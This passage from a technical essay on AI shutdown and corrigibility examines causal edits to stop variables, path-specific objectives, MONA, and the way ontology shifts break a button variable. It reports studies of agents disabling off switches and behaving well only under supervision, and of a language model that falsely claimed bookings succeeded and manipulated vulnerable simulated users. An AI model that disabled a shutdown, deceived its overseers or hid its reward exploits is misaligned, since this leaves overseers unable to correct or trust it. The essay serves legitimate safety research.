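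In the same discussion, Holtman objected to Armstrong and Gorman's diagram, in which the choice of opponent affects purchases only through the ranking and the knowledge. An opponent who stole all the player's possessions would also make the player buy replacements, so Holtman added a direct arrow from the choice of opponent to the purchase. He also drew an arrow between knowledge and ranking to make their connection explicit, and proposed resetting both variables in the planning world.

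This removes the mace's advantage in the example. But the designers would have to find every variable that changes along with the ranking, and each reset makes the program worse at its job. Holtman acknowledges the second problem. He says that if the aim is to weaken the program's pursuit of purchases this far, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

An overseer who reads reports is in a similar position to the player. Suppose designers protect the overseer's confidence in the agent by making the agent predict which tasks the overseer will approve as if that confidence had stayed at its original level. The agent can send a plain list of results and failures or a dashboard that makes its work look good. The dashboard raises the overseer's confidence and also leads the overseer to judge the work by the dashboard's numbers. If confidence and the way of judging always change together,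 the agent may attribute the approvals to the new way of judging. It then still expects dashboards to win approval and keeps sending them, which makes the overseer less likely to press the button.

Armstrong and Gorman suggest basing the edit on a random future event that the agent's present decisions cannot affect, as Armstrong's earlier utility indifference did. Such an event is unconnected to anything the agent is doing now, so no other variable can serve as a proxy for it. An overseer's decision to press the shutdown button just after reading the agent's report does not meet this condition, because the report can influence the decision.

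### Influence that training rewards

Training adjusts many agents to do more of whatever scored well before, and these agents choose their reports without consulting an explicit model. Designers might try to make such an agent indifferent to stops by discarding every training episode in which overseers pressed the button. In the remaining episodes, both kinds of report earn the full 20, so neither seems to have an advantage.

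If training keeps only the episodes that overseers did not stop, it can favor reassuring reports over candid ones. Suppose an agent sends 50 candid and 50 reassuring reports, and overseers stop half of the candid episodes and a tenth of the reassuring ones. That leaves 25 candid and 45 reassuring episodes, so an agent trained to imitate them will send reassuring reports 64% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of a reassuring report by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and after five rounds the agent sends them about 95% of the time. The agent can learn this without predicting how anyone will react to a report or representing the shutdown button.

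This effect depends on the training method. A method that reinforces only episodes with above-average reward would reinforce nothing here, because every remaining episode earns 20. Designers who use imitation could restore the original balance by counting each remaining candid episode twice and each reassuring one 1.11 times. But to calculate these weights, they need to know how likely overseers are to press the button after each kind of report.

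Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the wider problem of auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in the data a program receives caused by its own behaviour. The change can be desirable, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions. But a recommender meant to predict what users like can also raise its accuracy by making them more predictable. An incentive to do this is hidden if the program would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training, and a change to the training method can reveal it.

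One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The designers trained each program only on its immediate reward, so it should learn to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

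They then added population-based training, which runs many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. A program that cooperates now has probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to earn 0 at selection time, while a steady defector earns −0.5. Selection therefore favors programs that give up immediate reward for later reward, even though no individual program was trained to do so. In three out of five runs without this selection, a learner using Q-learning, a common method described below, still kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although it too was set to value only the immediate reward.

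The same kind of selection could act on reports to overseers. Each agent might learn only to do well on its current task, while its developers keep the versions that perform best over several months. A version will look better in that comparison if earlier reassuring reports have made its overseers more lenient.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another program benefits from its earlier actions. This lowered cooperation to near its original level in most settings, though it stayed as high as 20% with ten programs and selection after every step. The method did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests change faster and further.

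*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) connects the choice of training method to how an agent responds to being stopped. It studies reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the rewards it receives, in settings where an overseer sometimes replaces the program's action with another. Q-learning values an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the best action available next, even if the overseer will prevent that next action, so its estimates ignore the interruptions. Evolution strategies test variations of the whole policy and favour those that earn the highest total reward with the overseer's interventions in place.

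In a small grid world with an off switch, the Q-learning program left the switch alone, while the program trained by evolution strategies learned to disable it. Q-learning's failure to account for interference with its later actions also made it do badly in a second grid world. There it drank whisky for a small reward, even though this made many of its later actions random. The program trained by evolution strategies avoided the whisky.

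Another experiment comes closer to misleading an overseer. A program could do a task properly or exploit a flaw in its reward, either in a simulation or in reality. If it chose reality, a supervisor first checked what it would do in the simulation and made it abort if it would exploit the flaw there. In all 100 runs, evolution strategies produced a program that did the task properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. This earned a reward of 3, compared with 2 for doing the task properly in reality. Q-learning produced a program that tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor caught it. Langlois and Everitt prefer the Q-learning result because it makes the faulty reward obvious.

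Later experiments found similar behaviour in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model on approval from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the error and tended to react badly if the model mentioned it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, talk users out of their trip, or carry on as if it had not tried to book anything.

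In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded it for doing so. It learned to identify these users even when they made up only 2% of the total, and it behaved normally with the rest. An evaluator who sampled a few dozen conversations could easily miss this.

Williams and colleagues also used another language model to filter out problematic conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in others the model being trained learned subtler forms of manipulation that passed the filter, which is the same selection effect as in the example with 100 reports. The users were simulated, so the experiments don't measure how often real training would have this result. They also don't establish whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. Some of the model's reasoning in a private scratchpad was consistent with deliberate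 strategy, but most noticeably it made up justifications for whatever training had rewarded.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes a remedy that designers can apply to a planner's calculations or to the score used in training. They choose a set of variables Z that the agent should not use as a means, such as people's opinions, and a default action ā. The agent then chooses the action a that maximises

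E[U<sub>a, Z_ā</sub>],

its expected utility if it takes action a but Z develops as it would have done under ā. This is the same kind of substitution as in the test for an instrumental control incentive, now used to choose actions. The agent gets credit for what it achieves through other variables and none for what it achieves by changing Z.

In the example with reports, let Z be the overseers' confidence and let the candid report be the default. The agent now evaluates a reassuring report as though overseers were no more confident than after a candid one. It expects them to press the button half the time and to grant no extra computing time, so both reports are worth 15. If polishing the report takes any effort, the agent sends the candid one. The objective removes the motive that remained under do(B = unpressed), without making the agent expect that nobody will press the button.

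But protecting the overseers' confidence doesn't stop the agent from disabling the button. The agent still expects a press half the time, and it can get 19 by disabling the button. The designers must therefore include the press in Z as well. Disabling the button is then worth 14 and leaving it alone is worth 15, the same values as when a coin toss set B.

The paper illustrates the intended behaviour with a robot going to get an ice cream. The long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the robot arrives. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the person's position is protected, the agent takes the long path, but it still uses the short one if the person falls into the river for some other reason. Similarly, such an agent would not break a stop button to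 keep working, but it would take advantage if the button were already broken.

### What the objective requires designers to know

Designers need a causal graph that separates the variables they want to protect from the rest, which is hard when it is unclear how to divide up a real situation. They also have to observe the protected variables at least partly, but some, such as an overseer's confidence, are difficult to measure. Finally, they need to predict how those variables would have developed under the default. For this, the paper suggests simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the variables normally change, or freezing them at their current values.

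Experiments cannot supply all of this once the agent acts over several steps. Suppose the quality of the work after the first step affects later rewards both directly and through overseers' opinions. The objective counts only the direct effect. To measure that effect alone, the designers would need overseers to react to the work as it would have been under the default, while the agent continued with the work as it really is. A simulator can calculate both versions of the work from the same random numbers, but a real run produces only one.

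Freezing the variables requires the least prediction, but it can preserve a bad starting point. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a user, Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this at first but approves of it afterwards. A system that scores its actions by Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the same rule makes it show him conspiracy theories forever. Similarly, an agent whose designers froze the opinions of a complacent overseer would plan as though the overseer could never become more alert.

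The objective also does not prevent side effects. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* reran the news recommender from Krueger and colleagues with users' preferences protected in the score that selected among programs. Preferences drifted less than without the protection, and accuracy was barely lower. Context swapping looked better at first but led to more drift in the end. Even recommendations chosen at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommendations caused more, since they show people the same topics more often. The counterexample from Armstrong and Gorman raises the same difficulty. *Path-Specific Objectives* leaves such side effects for future research.

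*MONA* (2025), a later method, needs no model of how overseers' opinions develop. It trains an agent on the immediate reward for each action and an overseer's approval of that action, and ignores later rewards. A theorem in the paper shows that this agent has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one over all of them. The agent therefore gains nothing if a report it sends makes the overseer more lenient next week.

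The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for the report itself, so a reader who prefers good news will train it to deliver good news. The theorem also covers only the objective that each agent optimises. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the individual programs were just as short-sighted, but selection among them still favoured behaviour whose benefits came later.

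## When the agent's concepts change

Each edit described so far acts on a named part of the agent's world model, such as the press, the register or the overseers' confidence. An agent that keeps learning may replace its model with one that has no such part. The instruction do(B = unpressed) then has nothing to act on until the designers, or a program they wrote, decide what it means in the new model.

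This problem arises in an ontology shift, when the agent changes the concepts it uses to build its model and new variables replace old ones. Ordinary learning doesn't cause it. If overseers press the button more often than the agent expected, the agent may raise the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.7, but B still stands for the same event. Adding a variable for a typed command also leaves B unchanged.

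An agent's ontology is the set of things its model treats as existing. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies what happens to an agent's goal when that set changes. In one example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model. If that model doesn't contain atoms, the definition no longer refers to anything.

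Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work, separates two difficulties in telling an agent to make diamonds. People may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know but be unable to find diamonds inside the agent's model. With a stop button, the second difficulty is the main one, because designers can know exactly what they built and still be unable to find it in the model.

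### One button and ten machines

Suppose the agent with two periods of work learned its model from one-line summaries of earlier runs, and the model has a single variable B for the button. Later it reads the logs of individual machines and builds a more detailed model. Its work runs on ten machines, each of which earns 1 in the second period. When overseers press the button, a stop message goes out over the network. It reaches machines 1 to 8 immediately and machine 9 halfway through the period, but it never reaches machine 10, which has a faulty receiver. A press therefore leaves the agent 1.5 of the second period's 10 units, whereas the old model predicted none.

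The agent can still give up 1 unit to disable the button, so that no machine gets a message. Without an edit, it now expects 15.75 from leaving the button alone and 19 from disabling it. The designers want to carry over the edit do(B = unpressed), but several states of the new model could count as "unpressed":

| What the edit makes true | Leave | Disable | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 20 | 19 | Leave |
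| No machine ever receives the message | 20 | 19 | Leave |
| No machine has received it when the second period begins | 19.75 | 19 | Leave |
| Machine 1 does not receive it | 16.25 | 19 | Disable |
| At least one machine does not receive it | 15.75 | 19 | Disable |

The last translation has no effect, because machine 10 never receives the message and the statement is already true in every run. Yet it is a reasonable reading of the old variable, since a press stopped everything in the old model and "unpressed" could therefore mean that not everything has stopped. The fourth translation might appeal to designers who installed the agent's main program on machine 1. The third works here by a smaller margin, because the agent still loses 0.25 on average from the late message to machine 9. If the agent lost 0.2 instead of 1 by disabling the button, it would disable it under this translation too.

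"Pressed" has become a summary of other variables. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) studies such summaries, including years of education and gross domestic product. A summary is defined by its components, not caused by them, so no experiment can break the link. An intervention on the summary has to change the components, and many combinations of their values usually give the same summary value. The effect of the intervention is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies how to set the components.

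This ambiguity arose in research on heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes trials that used diet to change patients' total cholesterol. Some found that higher cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total combines a harmful type, LDL, with a protective type, HDL, and a diet can raise the total by raising either.

Tsao and colleagues also warn against keeping only the cases in which the components happen to produce the required total, instead of setting the components directly. This confuses selecting samples with running an experiment. A program would make the same mistake if it translated do(B = unpressed) by discarding every simulated run in which a message went out. The agent would then reason as if it had observed that nobody will press the button. The same fault led the agent described by Soares and colleagues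 to build an arm that presses the button after tails.

### Whose meaning of "pressed" counts

Wentworth and Lorell face this problem twice, because their design has one subagent that plans as though the button will be pressed and another that plans as though it won't. In *A shutdown problem proposal*, they ask how designers can make the subagents agree on what counts as a pressed button, so that their bets settle properly. They also ask how to make that definition match the human operator's, how to ensure that the intervention changes what the designers intended, and whether any of this will last as the subagents learn. They offer no answers, and one commenter agreed that these questions about concepts are among the central problems left.

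The bet could fail with ten machines. Suppose overseers press the button and the message reaches only eight of them. If the work subagent takes "pressed" to mean that every machine has received the message, while the shutdown subagent takes it to mean that at least one has, both will claim control of the second action. The bet could fail even if the subagents agree on what "pressed" means. If both require every machine to receive the message, the faulty receiver prevents the button from ever counting as pressed, and the work subagent keeps control no matter how often overseers press it.

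The translation also affects whether the agent has a reason to repair machine 10. If "pressed" means that somebody pushed the button, the shutdown subagent predicts that machine 10 will keep working after the push, so it gains by getting the receiver fixed. If "pressed" means that every machine receives the message, the shutdown subagent is certain that machine 10 will receive it even without a repair, so it expects to gain nothing from one.

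### Matching the behaviour of two models

De Blanc proposes carrying a goal from one model to another by comparing how the models behave. The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and that state produces a sensor reading. Each state in the old model has a utility. To score the new model's states, de Blanc looks for a function φ that maps each one to a probability distribution over the old states. If a state in the new model corresponds with equal probability to old states worth 10 and 0, its utility is 5.

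A second map runs in the opposite direction. De Blanc writes it φ<sup>−1</sup>, although it need not exactly undo the first. The two maps are good if either model can stand in for the other. Take a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action x, and translate the result back. If T<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> and T<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> are the tables of transition probabilities in the old and new models, this requires

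φ<sup>−1</sup>T<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup>φ ≈ T<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup>

for every action. The same must hold with the models exchanged, and translated states must produce similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. A program then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

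He tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four locations and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five locations. The best maps from ten searches match each end in the old model with the same end in the new one, so the agent still goes to the right. The new model's middle location has no counterpart in the old model, and φ divides it almost equally between the old model's two inner locations.

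If applied to the button, the method would probably match "all machines working" with unpressed and "all machines halted" with pressed. A state in which some machines have halted resembles the middle of the corridor, so the method might treat it as half pressed and half unpressed. A utility function can average the two, but an edit has to set the new model's variables to particular values.

Designers could use φ<sup>−1</sup> for this and replace "unpressed" with the mixture of new states it gives. Suppose the mixture is 70% no messages and 30% the messages that follow a press. The second period is then worth 7 + 0.45 = 7.45, so leaving the button alone yields 17.45 and disabling it yields 16.45. The agent leaves the button alone because it can't influence which messages arrive. An imprecise value does no harm as long as the edit holds all the right variables fixed.

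De Blanc's method doesn't identify those variables. Each of its states describes the whole environment, and the maps pair complete states without marking any part of them as the button. Designers could fix all ten messages or only the message to machine 1, and φ doesn't determine which is right. De Blanc leaves larger, structured models to others, along with changes to the agent's sensors and differences in the length of time steps. The shift to ten machines could involve all of these, since each machine has its own receiver and one message arrives halfway through a period.

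The search can also give several answers. Even in the corridor, it sometimes stopped at different local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change would improve. Pairs of maps can also tie exactly, because de Blanc requires the maps to depend only on the structure of the models, not their labels. If a stop message and a power-saving message halt the machines in the same way and respond in the same way to the agent's actions, swapping them leaves the total unchanged. Designers who edit the power-saving message by mistake would leave the agent's reason to block the stop message intact.

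De Blanc suggests that programmers could specify a family of models in advance and translate the agent's goal into each one before turning the agent on. They could then compare, in each model, the value of leaving a stop button alone with the value of disabling it. This would not help if the agent adopted a model that nobody had anticipated.

### When a counterpart must exist

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can be certain that its concepts have counterparts in another agent's model. Two models can make the same predictions about everything observable while using different hidden variables, so tests of an agent's predictions may not reveal that its concepts have changed.

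Their theorem concerns two observations, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, and two models that each contain a hidden variable. In each model, once the hidden variable is known, X<sub>1</sub> gives no further information about X<sub>2</sub>. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. They proved that the first model's hidden variable can be computed from any hidden variable the second model might use if and only if the first model's variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either observation alone determines it. The temperature of a gas approximately satisfies both conditions. A measurement in any part of the container gives the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, distant parts vary independently.

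Suppose the hidden variable is whether overseers press the stop button, and the observations are the logs of machines 1 and 10. Machine 1's log shows a press, but machine 10's log looks the same whether or not they press it, so redundancy fails. Designers could instead use the combined logs of machines 1 to 5 as one observation and those of machines 6 to 10 as the other, since either group's logs show a press. Mediation might still fail if a network fault sometimes delayed messages to both groups, because the delays would be correlated even given that somebody pressed the button.

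The theorem allows for small errors, but even these may be too large for an agent with a long job. Suppose each group of logs leaves 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the press, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The new model's variable could then leave up to 0.1 bits, enough for it to be wrong about the press in about one run in 80. If those errors were missed stops, q would be about 0.0125, well above the threshold of 0.001 for an agent with a hundred further periods of work.

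The theorem also applies only if both models make the same predictions about the two observations, but an agent often changes its model because the new one predicts better. Even when the theorem applies, someone has to find the counterpart.

### Tying the stop variable to a register

The agent's computer keeps receiving readings from the same sensors no matter how its model changes. Designers might therefore try to avoid relying on the agent's concepts by defining the stop variable as the value in the register where the stop signal arrives.

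Holtman makes this kind of definition precise with two functions. The function sr extracts the sensor readings that reach the agent's computer from a state of the real environment, and srp extracts the corresponding predicted readings from a state of the planning world. His test of a world model compares their outputs, which ties srp to the real sensors. After an ontology shift, designers would need a new srp that passes the same test. They could check it against real readings, which they can't do for a concept such as "the overseers want to stop me".

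De Blanc considered defining goals by sensor readings but rejected the idea, because readings are only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may manipulate whatever supplies them. Holtman accepts this drawback in his own approach. If the reward function reads the number of paperclips from an input register, the agent becomes what he calls an "input register value optimizer". It can raise the number by making more paperclips, altering the sensor that counts them, or altering its own computer so that the register holds a higher number. His cap on the reward limits the gain from tampering but does not always remove the incentive to tamper.

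He also proposes a decoy button for an agent that finds an easy way past the alarms around its computer. Pressing the decoy earns more than any tampering could, and breaking into the area around it carries a smaller penalty than breaking into the computer, so the agent goes for the decoy first. Pressing it actually halts the agent, but the planning world leaves out this halt, so the decoy relies on the same kind of edit as the stop button.

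The agent can increase its reward by writing a higher paperclip count into the reward register, but it gains nothing by writing "no stop" into the stop register, because the edit either fixes that register's value or removes its effects. Disabling the button likewise gained it nothing in the original example.

Some of the worry does apply to the stop register. The two registers may be in the same computer, and an agent that breaks in to change the reward register may damage the stop register, which has no value in its plans. The stop register's reading is also only a stand-in for what overseers do. If the agent takes the button apart for scrap, the register may read "no stop" from then on. A good model will predict this correctly, so it can pass Holtman's test even though the button no longer works.

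A definition based on sensor readings is also less stable when the hardware changes. Once the agent's work spreads to ten machines, there are ten registers. An edit that refers only to the register in machine 1 gives the agent 16.25 for leaving the button alone and 19 for disabling it. Designers would have to extend the edit each time the agent started using another machine, and they would miss any machine it rented without their knowledge.

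A commenter on *A shutdown problem proposal* would instead have the agent treat the button as a sensor for whether people have a good reason to shut it down. An agent that values shutting down when people have such a reason gains nothing from a false reading, just as a robot that mines diamonds gains nothing from a fake picture of a diamond. But "a good reason to shut it down" is a concept in the agent's model, so an ontology shift can change its meaning, which is the problem the register was supposed to avoid.

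Designers who keep the register can still check the agent's forecasts for signs of failure. Holtman suggests adding up the predicted probabilities of a break-in at the computer or the decoy over several hundred future time steps and halting the agent if the total passes a threshold. The same check could cover a predicted loss of the heartbeat on the stop wire. If a translated edit failed and the agent planned to cut the wire, its forecast would show the lost heartbeat before it acted, provided the new srp could still read the heartbeat.

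## Where an intervention could be made in a language-model agent

The planners described so far keep their world model separate from the code that chooses actions, but a language-model agent doesn't. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and the agent acts by writing text, such as a command, that other software carries out. The network uses its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, to compute the text of the next action directly from the text so far. If the weights encode a stop variable, it is unlabeled, so designers must find it before they can apply do(B = unpressed).

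*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Two theorems make the idea of an implicit world model precise.

### What capable agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a wide enough range of interventions on the environment's variables. The agent knows which intervention has taken place but cannot retrain after it.

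The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent can take a long job, worth 10 if nobody presses the stop button and 0 if somebody does, or a short job that is always worth 6. It should take the long job whenever the probability of a press is below 0.4. The agent is then told that somebody will switch on a fault alarm with probability m, and will otherwise hold the button up so that it can't be pressed. If the agent changes from the long job to the short one at m = 0.5, it is acting as though switching on the alarm leads to a press with probability 0.8, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Other mixtures of interventions reveal the rest of the graph.

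If the agent always decides optimally, this procedure recovers the exact graph and probabilities for every variable that affects its utility, except in a few finely tuned environments. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the graph may be missing weak arrows. The original proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the variables its utility depends on, so it excludes agents that can disable a shutdown button. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment.

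The second theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider goals made up of as many as n sub-goals and an agent that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They proved that the agent's policy determines the probability P of each next state, given the current state and action, with an error of at most

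√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Their method repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and infers from the agent's first action which goal it is more likely to achieve. They tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, although every agent failed completely at some goals. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned these probabilities at all. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can observe only partially.

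These results make it reasonable to expect a very capable language-model agent to have something like a causal model, but they don't locate a stop variable in it. Both procedures use only the agent's choices, not its weights. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. The theorem also cannot determine the direction of causation between two things that change in the same time step, such as a panel light and an input register, because almost any set of transition probabilities fits both directions.

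The theorem's guarantee can also be too loose to show that an agent has learned about stops that were rare in training. Suppose an agent succeeds 96% as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 50 sub-goals. If an action leads to a stop with probability 0.5, the theorem guarantees that the recovered probability is within about 0.1 of the truth. If the true probability is 0.001, the theorem allows an error of 0.0065, so the agent could meet its conditions without having learned that stops happen. For the guaranteed error to fall below 0.001, the agent would have to do equally well on goals with up to about 2,080 sub-goals. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if a shutdown is permanent.

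### An explicit causal model beside the language model

Designers can avoid searching the weights by building a causal model outside them. The language model proposes actions, and ordinary software scores each one in a graph with a labelled stop variable. The intervention do(B = unpressed) then works as it does in a planner. People can inspect the graph for mistakes, although someone has to supply it first.

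In *Causal-aware Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, Llama 3 8B, write a causal graph for Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Their example includes a correct arrow from trees to wood and a doubtful one from trees to stone. They expected the model to produce some false arrows, so they tested every arrow in a separate copy of the game. To test the arrow from trees to wood, they surrounded the agent with trees, had it chop one and checked whether its supply of wood changed. The corrected graph then helped to set sub-goals for a reinforcement learner, and they reported improved decisions across 22 tasks.

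The paper's general rule for these tests is worse than its tree example. The rule rejects the arrow from X to Y if Y is equally probable after observing X and after setting X, but those probabilities are also equal when X causes Y and the two share no hidden common factor. For instance, the grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is running, whether someone sees it running or switches it on. Applied to a stop button, the rule could delete the correct arrow from the press to the halt. The tree test avoids this error because it checks whether the effect changes when the agent acts on the cause.

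Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a paper for a conference in May 2027, study agents that coordinate separate modules, such as payment and delivery in a shop. They prove that if a hidden factor influences both the agent's action and its outcome, a model that learns only from records keeps an error that more records cannot remove. Their system, Causal Compose, therefore logs what happens in other modules after each action and adds an arrow once it has detected a matching response. To find all E true arrows with probability 1 − δ, it needs at most

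ln(E/δ) / (qr)

trials per arrow, where q is the lowest probability that the relevant action takes place in a trial and r the lowest probability that the system detects the response. With 20 arrows, a 5% risk of missing any and perfect detection, 12 trials are enough if every action takes place in half of them. If overseers press the stop button in only one trial in a thousand, the figure rises to about 6,000, and if they never press it, no number of trials is enough. The theorem also doesn't limit false arrows, such as one from a stop route that doesn't exist. In their experiments, Song and Cai found that causal structure improved planning most clearly for agents that use software tools.

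*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested whether a learned graph helps a planner avoid harm. The study used 408 training runs and seven artificial environments, five with 10 variables and two with 20. In each episode, the planner simulated six candidate actions three steps ahead and discarded any that it expected to push a safety variable past a limit. If none remained, it took no action. The scores below measure safety violations on a scale where 0 is the score of a planner that knows the true model and 1 is the score of one that expects its actions to change nothing.

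| Test | Model with a learned causal graph | Best model without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, one changed at a time | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, two changed at once | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, one changed at a time | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The first difference is within the noise. The second is more persuasive because no model had seen two simultaneous changes in training. The causal model recovered the true graph in all 15 runs with 10 variables but still fell well short of the planner that knew the true model. None of the models tested was a language model.

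An earlier version of the paper reported a 36-fold reduction in safety violations. Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding that, in every run, the model had learned a causal graph with no arrows. The original task had not exposed this because it tested only whether a model predicted that a variable set to a value would have that value.

A shutdown test could miss the same fault. If the planner's causal graph has no arrows, it contains no connection between the shutdown button and reward, so the planner has no reason to disable the button, with or without the edit. Designers might credit the edit when the planner leaves the button alone, but the test would not show whether the edit works once the model has learned the arrows.

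A graph may also add little to ordinary predictions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without a graph on matched data. It finds no direct benefit from the graph when the models can observe everything, but the graph helps when part of the environment is hidden or its layout changes. The paper describes learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensor readings with few interventions as "practically intractable". Designers who wanted a model to learn the stop variable from raw logs would face this difficulty.

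Another approach uses the language model only to answer narrow questions. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, start from a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100 on it, though that model dates from 2023 and its score is weak evidence about current ones. They argue that models trained with standard methods cannot reliably distinguish causal graphs whose descriptions are nearly identical. This argument assumes that training changes a network's internal features very little. Their alternative is to ask an unmodified language model whether one variable would change after an intervention on another. A separate program then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate graph.

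On a new benchmark of 18,000 problems with 7 to 24 variables, this method beat models trained for the task by an average of 24%. But the correct answer to every problem is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would get a perfect score. The proof that the method finds the right graph assumes that the language model answers correctly more than half the time. If the model represents the panel light as the cause of the halt, it may give the same wrong answer however many times the program queries it.

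Even a correct graph can fail if the language model's reward estimates already include the chance of a button press. Suppose the software prompts the model for the reward each plan will earn. Overseers press the button half the time, and the model's estimates reflect this: 15 for leaving the button alone and 19 for disabling it. If the software enters these figures as direct effects of the plans, do(B = unpressed) leaves them unchanged and the agent disables the button. The designers would have to prompt for the reward with and without a press and use the graph to combine the two.

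### An instruction to suppose that no stop will come

Designers could also instruct the language model to plan as though nobody will stop it. This supposition replaces the intervention, and the model has to infer what follows from it.

An instruction in ordinary language to suppose that nobody will press the shutdown button can be read as describing either an observation or an intervention. Suppose a risky plan earns 30 if it succeeds, which happens half the time, and nothing if it fails, while a safe plan earns 20. Overseers press the button only when the risky plan is failing, and they always press it then. If the agent reads the instruction as an intervention, the risky plan can still fail without anyone pressing the button, so its expected value is 15 and the agent chooses the safe plan. If the agent reads it as an observation that nobody will press the button, it can infer that the risky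 plan will succeed and earn 30. The agent might also read the instruction as an order to prevent a shutdown, which is the opposite of what the designers want. Better reasoning doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because each choice follows correctly from one reading of the instruction.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* has a result about disbelief that covers a supposition like this only if the agent cannot influence the event. To disbelieve in an event, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible history by the probability that the event did not happen in it, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

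The paper's example is a robot that gives wristbands to concertgoers who are old enough to drink, and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. A person checks the ages of a random 1% of guests. The robot gives everybody a wristband because this lets it sell more drinks. If it acts as though a person will check every guest, it gives wristbands only to guests it believes are adults. The condition holds here because the robot cannot influence the random checks. But an overseer's decision to press a stop button usually depends on what the agent has done, so the proof does not cover an instruction to assume that no one will press it.

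More exact wording would help, such as asking the model to assume that an outside mechanism holds the button up whatever anyone does. But this could bring back Taylor's problem of an agent that prepares for people to resist when the button fails. The model may also give the instruction less weight than other text, such as a log of past halts or a message announcing a stop at noon.

An agent that takes the instruction literally also has reason to think a real stop request is a mistake or a forgery. This matters when the model has to respond to the request, as in *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts stop requests into recorded runs. Designers who use this kind of instruction therefore need code outside the language model that can halt the agent.

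### Edits to internal activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. If designers could find the activations that represent a coming stop, they could overwrite them with values that mean "no stop", regardless of what the text implies. This would be the closest equivalent inside the network to the do-operator.

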